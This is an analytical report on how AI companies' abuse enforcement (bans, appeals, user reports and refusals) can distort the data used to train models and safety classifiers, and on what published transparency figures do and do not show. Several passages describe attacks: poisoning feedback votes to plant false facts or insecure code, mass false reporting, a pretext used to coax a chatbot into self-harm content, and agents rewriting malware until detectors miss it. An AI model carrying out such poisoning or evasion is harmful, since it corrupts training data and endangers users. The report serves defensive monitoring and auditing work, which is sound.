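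The mistake can also reinforce itself. If Anthropic counted the trainee's three attempts as violations, its stricter detection for repeat offenders could block the trainee more often, and each block would seem to confirm the earlier ones.

How the model refuses affects what users do next. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, users escalate or stop interacting. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated direct refusals far worse than full compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises research in which people reacted better to safe general information than to an unexplained refusal. A short explanation and a permitted alternative might therefore be more useful to honest users and keep more of them in the data.

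When innocent users leave, a classifier can seem to improve. Suppose it flags 100 phishers and 900 trainees, for a precision of 10%. If half the trainees stop using the service, its precision rises to 18% (100 of 550 flags), even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case of this kind, in which an app's existing users seem to confirm a model's predictions while the wider population contradicts them.

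The company can look for this by checking how many users return after a block that reviewers later judged wrong. For low-risk categories, but not for weapons, it could also exempt a small random share of borderline requests from blocking and compare what those users do with what blocked users do.

### False reports and misleading feedback

Some people may try to influence the training data directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose notes mentioned "abusive reporting of dissidents' social media accounts" as one of many tactics. Those reports went to social media companies, but an AI company that turned user reports into labels without checking them could train its model to flag whatever an organised group wanted to suppress.

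*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a related attack works on language models. The attacker uses prompts that sometimes produce a chosen false or harmful reply, then upvotes that reply and downvotes the others. If developers train on the votes, the model's behavior changes persistently for all users. A single ordinary user could use this method to add false facts to a model, make it write less secure code or plant false financial news. The experiment used votes, so applying the result to abuse reports is an inference, but both let outsiders supply labels.

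Users can give misleading feedback without planning to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a real conversation in which a user got around a model's safeguards and then praised the harmful answer. A system that treated praise as a sign of quality would reward that answer.

A burst of similar reports from new or linked accounts is suspicious, especially if reviewers dismiss most of them. The simplest defence is to take the label from the reviewer's finding rather than from the report, as described earlier. A company can also cap the number of training examples from any one account or group. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates a limit on the damage an attacker can do while watching the training and adjusting to it. The paper tested this on a simple reward model, so it offers no guarantee for a large one.

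### Bans that move misuse elsewhere

A user banned from one service may continue the misuse elsewhere. The same user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. In an earlier report, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after being disrupted. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

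OpenAI was right to refuse, but a count of harmful replies would make the phishing campaign look as if it had been prevented. If the most capable offenders move elsewhere, a growing share of the cases left to train on will come from careless ones. The company might then conclude that phishing has become rarer and cruder.

When a company's detections fall but victims, banks and other AI companies report as much misuse as before, this suggests that the misuse has moved elsewhere. It could also mean that users have found a way past the classifier, and only an investigation can show which has happened. Sharing information between companies helps in both cases.

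### Refusals that remove the evidence

Suppose users send 1,000 phishing requests a month. In June the model writes 300 of the emails, and engineers use those replies to teach the next version what to avoid. By September the model writes only three. If engineers build each new training set from the latest month's bad replies, phishing almost disappears from it. A later model trained from a new starting point might learn too little about phishing and begin writing the emails again. A classifier that screens replies has a similar problem, because it gets few new examples of finished phishing emails.

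Hardt's work on language models offers some theoretical support for this concern. The basic formula allows the mix of contexts (the text a model responds to) to change between training rounds, provided every relevant context stays represented. If phishing requests drop out entirely, the formula gives no guarantee about how the model will answer them. But the result concerns idealised training on text, and the paper doesn't test refusals. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow this loop in a deployed chatbot, so it is best to treat the loop as a plausible risk.

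If harmful replies in a category almost disappear from the logs and a new model version then does worse on old prompts from that category, this suggests a feedback loop. A low count of harmful replies alone could mean that the earlier training worked.

Engineers can prevent the loop by keeping the old prompts and generating new replies to them under the current policy each time they train a model. The earlier advice to use a prompt for testing once the current model handles it well applies only to further training of that model. Its successor may still need to learn from such prompts, so it makes sense to reserve some for training and others for testing. For classifiers, a helpful-only model can write the harmful replies that the deployed model no longer produces.

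### Loops worth keeping

Some feedback loops are useful. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each operation in its September 2026 threat report to strengthen its safeguards, and that persistent attackers continuously test them. If the company corrects weaknesses quickly, those attackers have to keep finding new methods. In the spam game, the spammer gives up on an email when disguising it takes more effort than the email is worth. If the spammer would add 15 words to an email but not 25, a filter that takes 25 words to evade would stop that email, even though the filter can be beaten.

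*Yuvion LLM* (2026) describes a moderation model built around such a loop. Its developers train the model on successful evasions, corrections from staff, and mistakes found in later quality checks. They expect each round to produce a model "strictly harder to evade". That may not always hold, since the filter in the spam experiment became vulnerable to old tricks when it was retrained against new ones. But Yuvion's developers test each update before release, both on a fixed set and on the specific failures it should correct.

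Peng and colleagues' experiment suggested that fast correction is better suited to phishing than to biological weapons. In both cases, each round of the loop needs some information from outside the classifier, such as an attack that an investigator has confirmed, because the classifier's own flags add nothing new.

### A monitoring routine

A company can watch for all four loops with the same routine:

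1. **Run every version on fixed test sets.** The examples must stay out of training, and new ones should go into a separate set so that old results remain comparable. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven public benchmarks and publishes each model's verdict and confidence on every item, which makes it possible to see exactly which answers changed. It also warns that attackers could use such results to find a moderator that misses a particular harm, so a company needs private tests as well.
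2. **Reserve part of the review effort for random conversations.** A company might set aside 10% of its reviews, with a minimum for each category, and protect that quota when flags pile up. Reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's score before they decide. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), which describes a tool for monitoring the messaging app Telegram, similarly suggests asking users to rate a full sample of posts to get representative feedback.
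3. **Record how each label came about.** The record should include the classifier version and threshold, whether a person confirmed the verdict, and whether the conversation came from a flag, a report, an appeal or the random quota. The Telegram tool stores users' corrections alongside the original classification, so its developers can see what changed.
4. **Compare old verdicts with outside evidence after a delay.** Victims' complaints, court cases and tips from other companies may take months to arrive. Every quarter, the company could take the evidence that has come in about conversations from six months earlier and check what its systems decided at the time. It should keep the original verdicts unchanged, because a later correction would hide the mistake.

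The fixed tests can show that a new version has lost something an earlier one learned, but they miss any trick that nobody has added to them. The random quota can reveal such a trick if it is common enough and reviewers recognise it. Outside evidence sometimes reveals problems that both miss, though too late to stop the release that caused them. If the results of these checks conflict with the company's ordinary enforcement figures, engineers should stop adding unreviewed flags to the training data until they know why.

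## Checking the labs' published enforcement figures

The checks described so far need a company's own logs. People outside the company have to work with what it publishes, which is mostly counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports, along with documents that European law requires and case studies of unusual attackers. Companies don't publish these to explain how they train their models. Readers can still learn something from them, but only after working out what each number measures.

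### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year on its transparency hub. The table combines four editions of that page, and the last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
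| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's page doesn't explain any of these increases.

It helps to check first how a lab defines a ban. In mid-2025, Anthropic described its bans as a response to violations of the Usage Policy. By January 2026, it had added violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions to that description. If the company began counting those bans when it changed the wording, the earlier and later totals measure different things. But the new wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so the change can't explain the jump that followed.

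Anthropic's revenue also rose roughly eightfold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). If the number of accounts grew as fast, the company may have been banning much the same share of them as before. The hub doesn't list the number of active accounts, though, and revenue is a poor substitute because existing customers may have spent more.

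Bulk sign-ups could also have added millions of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude in places where the company doesn't offer it, including China. These services spread their traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time. Producing the extra 10 million bans would take about 500 networks of that size, or far fewer if each network replaced its banned accounts many times.

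Growth and bulk sign-ups together seem the most likely explanation, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed. This matters for training because bans for fraudulent sign-ups make poor labels for text.

### Why the ban total doesn't measure misuse

Anthropic counts accounts, and an account may represent much more or much less than one offender. The 20,000 fraudulent accounts belonged to a single network, for example, and one banned business may have had thousands of innocent users.

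The holder of a banned account may not be the offender. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If an AI company banned the account behind such a key, its total of banned accounts would include the victim of a theft.

The total also depends on how much of the abuse the company detects. A company with 100,000 abusive accounts that detects 10% of them will ban 10,000. If better safeguards then cut the number of abusive accounts to 50,000 and better detection finds 30% of those, it will ban 15,000, so the published figure will rise by 50% even though misuse has halved.

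### Why overturned bans don't give an error rate

In early 2026, 10.6% of appeals succeeded. About 96% of banned accounts never appealed, so the share of all bans that were wrong may be different.

The figures give a rough range for the number of mistaken bans. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or 0.4% of its bans. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, it made about 1.2 million. The real number is probably well below 1.2 million, since an honest user has much more reason to appeal than a network that can open another account, though some honest users give up. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and at one point warned of slow replies after a launch.

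Slow replies also complicate the success rate, because Anthropic may receive an appeal in one period and decide it in a later one. Some of the 42,000 reversals could therefore belong to appeals from 2025, but this can't explain the increase. Even if Anthropic had carried over all 52,000 appeals from late 2025, the success rate would still have been 9.3%. The true increase could also be larger than the figures show, if many of the 398,000 appeals were still waiting at the end of June.

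At the late-2025 success rate, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, about 29,000 fewer than there were. One faulty rule, such as a check that misread users' locations, could have caused all the extra reversals. Enforcement may also have become less accurate in general, or the staff who hear appeals may have become more lenient. An engineer would want to know which, because a location error would not affect the phishing labels, while a bad classifier may have made thousands of them wrong.

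An internal appeal also tests only whether the company's staff will change their minds. Social media users in the EU can take a dispute to an outside body, and the results are very different. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of disputes overall and 52% of those about content the platform had removed.

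These disputes suggest that a company may reverse a much smaller share of its own decisions than an outside reviewer would. They don't imply that half of Anthropic's bans are wrong, because they are a selected group and involve judgements about posts rather than fraudulent sign-ups.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026. The hub gives no figure as a proportion of a total. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) quotes the filing's wording, which covers use "in violation of our usage policy or commercial terms". Revenue for the period was $33.2 billion, so the estimate comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

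This estimate measures money rather than how common misuse is. A free account used for phishing adds nothing to it, while a large reseller might add millions of dollars even if nobody asked Claude for anything harmful. The wording also doesn't specify whether a customer that broke a rule in one project is counted for its spending on that project or for all its spending. EconoTimes makes clear that the estimate covers only customers whom Anthropic identified.

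The filing is still useful because Anthropic told investors in it that stricter enforcement could affect its revenue and growth. A company with that incentive might ban fewer paying customers even if their behaviour hadn't changed, so a future fall in bans wouldn't necessarily mean that misuse had fallen.

### Child-safety reports

American AI companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house mentioned earlier. Anthropic's totals have risen even faster than its bans, but it changed both its detection methods and the unit it counts in during that period.

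| Period | Anthropic's total | What it counts | Detection methods described |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash-matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash-matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash-matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash-matching and classifiers |

The rise from 613 to 5,005 coincides with the first mention of classifiers, so at least part of it may come from better detection. The next rise coincides with a change of unit, which matters because one report can cover several images. In the 2026 breakdown, Anthropic attributes 12,614 of the reports, or 84%, to hash-matching. That is more than double the previous total, so classifiers can't be the main cause of the second rise.

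Another 2,018 reports came from the classifier for new material, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. The three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, which could come from a fourth category, a late correction or a mistake. It is 1.7% of the total, so it changes little. Still, adding up the parts is a quick check worth making before relying on any such table.

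For the same six months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports, more than eight times Anthropic's number. These figures don't show how likely each service's users are to upload abuse material, because the services differ in their number of users and in how people use images on them, and the companies may count different things. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a summary of an Ars Technica article, explains that OpenAI's figures include requests for abuse material as well as uploads.

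The number of pieces of content per report can vary widely, as OpenAI's figures show. In the first half of 2024 it sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, but in the first half of 2026 it sent slightly more reports than pieces of content. A reader therefore can't use a fixed ratio to convert Anthropic's new unit into its old one. OpenAI's reports also rose 79-fold in the year to mid-2025, from 947 to 75,027. Crime alone is very unlikely to explain an increase of that size. More users, new ways to upload images and changes in reporting practice probably account for much of it.

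Google publishes its reports to NCMEC too, but Briefly notes that the company doesn't specify how many relate to AI. Its total can't be compared with either of the others.

Few of Anthropic's reports are useful for training a classifier, because most concern known images. The 2,018 reports from the classifier for new material are the most likely to contain examples that other systems would have missed.

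### What the European reports cover

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face stricter duties. Anthropic calculated that it was well below this threshold in the six months to October 2025. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the European Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which would subject it to the stricter duties.

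The Act's authors had social networks and marketplaces in mind, where users post things for other people to see. A chatbot fits awkwardly, and the companies have drawn the boundaries in different places:

- For 2024, OpenAI counted ChatGPT only where it terminated accounts over content or moderated particular features, such as shared links. Its 2025 report covers ChatGPT more generally, along with search, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the first version of its video generator, Sora.
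- Anthropic reports on "some aspects" of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and remarks that the EU's template doesn't always suit such a service.
- Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* argues that Bing's AI features don't generally involve content moderation as the Act defines it, because the user doesn't provide the output. The company describes its safeguards anyway.

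Microsoft has a reasonable point about the legal definition. But if every AI company took the same position, the Act would produce little information about how models reply, which is the part of a chatbot that matters most for training. At present, totals from different reports can't be compared without checking what each one covers.

### Reading the data templates

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their European figures in spreadsheets that follow a common EU template. In *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, which compiles reports from 30 large services, Maynard notes that the second half of 2025 was the first period in which such reports followed the template in full. The template includes indicators of precision and recall for automated detection. These are the first figures to look for, but they mean little unless the company also explains which cases it tested. As the earlier examples showed, recall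 measured on cases a system has already flagged will be far too high.

Maynard found that on very large platforms, the number of actions a company took on its own initiative covers all enforcement of its terms, not just the violations its software caught. Automated detection accounts for anywhere from none of that total to about 99%. The AI companies use the same template, so readers need the automated count to draw conclusions about their classifiers.

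OpenAI explains several other conventions in its cover letter for 2025. An empty cell means the question doesn't apply, while a zero means it applies but nothing happened. A median response time of "0 hours" means up to half an hour. The median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each contains. For example, a category might contain 10,000 reports of one kind, with a median response time of one hour, and five reports of each of two other kinds, with medians of 40 and 60 hours. The spreadsheet would list 40 hours for the category, although OpenAI handled the typical report in one hour.

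The letter also warns that the data may not be comparable between services or between years. As described earlier, each action is counted separately and warnings are recorded as suspensions, so a rise in OpenAI's "suspensions" could come from a decision to warn more users first.

### What companies offer as evidence of accuracy

The DSA requires companies to give indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that a new version of its moderation model had scored 42% better on an internal test, with gains in 98% of the languages tested, but it did not give an error rate.

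The test measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots a classifier's precision against its recall as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.10 to 0.142, and classifiers with those scores differ greatly in quality. The result also comes from a test set rather than from ordinary traffic.

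OpenAI added that the violations that can lead to a ban "are typically a result of manual review", and that experts regularly check the reviewers' work. People also review samples of the automated systems' output. An automated system then tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and repeated misuse can lead to a ban. This sensible arrangement suggests that many of OpenAI's bans are based on better labels than raw flags. But outsiders need to know how often the reviewers were wrong, and the checks on their work must have produced that figure or could easily have done so.

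Microsoft lists the measures Bing tracks for its classifiers, including precision, recall, error rate, and blocking too much or too little, but publishes no values for them. It reports 1,817 appeals over image and video generation for the first half of 2026, but not the number of suspensions or successful appeals, so readers can't calculate even the crude ratios in Anthropic's table.

The same report is unusually direct about how enforcement affects training data. Images that users upload to Bing's visual search and image generator may help train the company's image-matching algorithms, and scanning the uploads keeps abuse material out of that training data.

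Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the services that the EU classes as very large platforms or search engines. Anyone who wants a figure for Gemini needs to look for it by name, because a total for Google's platforms mostly reflects videos, shop listings and search results. OpenAI's public page gives worldwide counts of child-safety reports and government requests but not of bans or appeals, so readers can't use it to produce a version of Anthropic's table for ChatGPT.

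### What threat reports add

Unlike the tables, threat reports describe individual operations in detail. One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves a group that the company links to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and kept rewriting any program that had been caught until nothing detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the targets. An operation like this might account for only a handful of accounts in a ban total that includes millions of fraudulent sign-ups.

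Engineers who design safeguards can learn from the case that a classifier should look for a cycle of detection and rewriting, and they can generate examples of it. Anthropic says in general terms that it strengthened its safeguards after each case, but readers can't tell from that statement whether it retrained a classifier, changed Claude or blocked some accounts and web addresses.

A case of misuse is published only if the company detects it, decides to investigate it and then chooses to write about it. The September report covers seven areas, from fraud to conventional weapons, but a count of its cases by area would reflect its writers' interests more than how people misuse Claude. OpenAI's report on the Cambodian scam network has the same limit.

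What a threat report leaves out also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, and notes that they have strong cybersecurity safeguards. The safeguards may explain this, but the report covers the nine months from December 2025 to August 2026, and the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of that time and Mythos 5 not at all. Few attackers had much opportunity to misuse the models, and investigations of those who did may not have finished in time for the report.

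### A test of OpenAI's reporting form

Outsiders can also test a company's enforcement directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this in 2025 with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On September 16, researchers held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation. The next day they picked the 20 most harmful replies and reported each one through OpenAI's European web form.

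They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one reply, on September 24. It didn't identify which report it was answering, address the harmful content or offer any next step. On its help page, OpenAI says that it reviews such reports and that they may lead to removal, restriction "or other appropriate action".

Nineteen failures out of 20 is a poor result, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. All the reports came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so a reviewer could have merged them into one case and answered once. The test also measured only replies to the user, not what OpenAI did internally. A fairer estimate would need reports from many accounts, over several weeks, about different kinds of harm.

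The researchers turned off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models, because they didn't want the harmful replies to become training data. Under OpenAI's terms, the company couldn't train on those conversations, even if it took the reports seriously. It could still have written its own test prompts about the same weakness. A future test could use two sets of accounts, one with the setting on and one with it off, and send the same prompts to later models. An improvement on both sets might still come from unrelated training.

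### The figures an outsider would need

A company could make its enforcement much easier to judge by publishing five figures every six months. The examples in the table are invented.

| Figure | Example | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans for content, separate from location, payment and sign-up fraud | 300,000 of 1 million | How many bans could supply labels for text |
| Mistakes in a random sample of the content bans | 40 of 1,000 | An error rate that doesn't depend on who appeals |
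| Violations in a random sample of traffic | 100 of 1 million | How common misuse is, including misuse that nothing flagged |
| Flagged conversations used in training, and the share a person had confirmed | 20,000 for classifiers and 500 for the main model, 90% confirmed | Whether enforcement data changed a model, and which one |
| Violations caught and harmless requests blocked, before and after retraining | 80% to 88% caught, 0.3% blocked both times | Whether the change helped |

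Producing the second figure would take only about 167 hours if reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 bans. If they found 40 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 5.4%, so between 9,000 and 16,000 of the 300,000 users would have been banned wrongly. The range based on Anthropic's appeals is far wider, from 42,000 to 1.2 million. The reviewers should not know the original decision, and ideally some would work for an outside auditor.

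The fourth figure is the only one that directly connects enforcement with training. It is missing from Anthropic's hub, OpenAI's transparency page and Microsoft's report on Bing. A count of conversations alone is misleading, because one investigated case can lead to thousands of artificial examples, but companies could fix this by reporting those examples on a separate line.

A better objection to the fifth figure is that it could help attackers. If a company announced that it catches 95% of requests for malware but 30% of disguised phishing, fraudsters would learn that disguised phishing is more likely to get through. The company could avoid this by publishing one combined result for all common harms and giving the detailed results to an auditor or regulator. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the other four figures.
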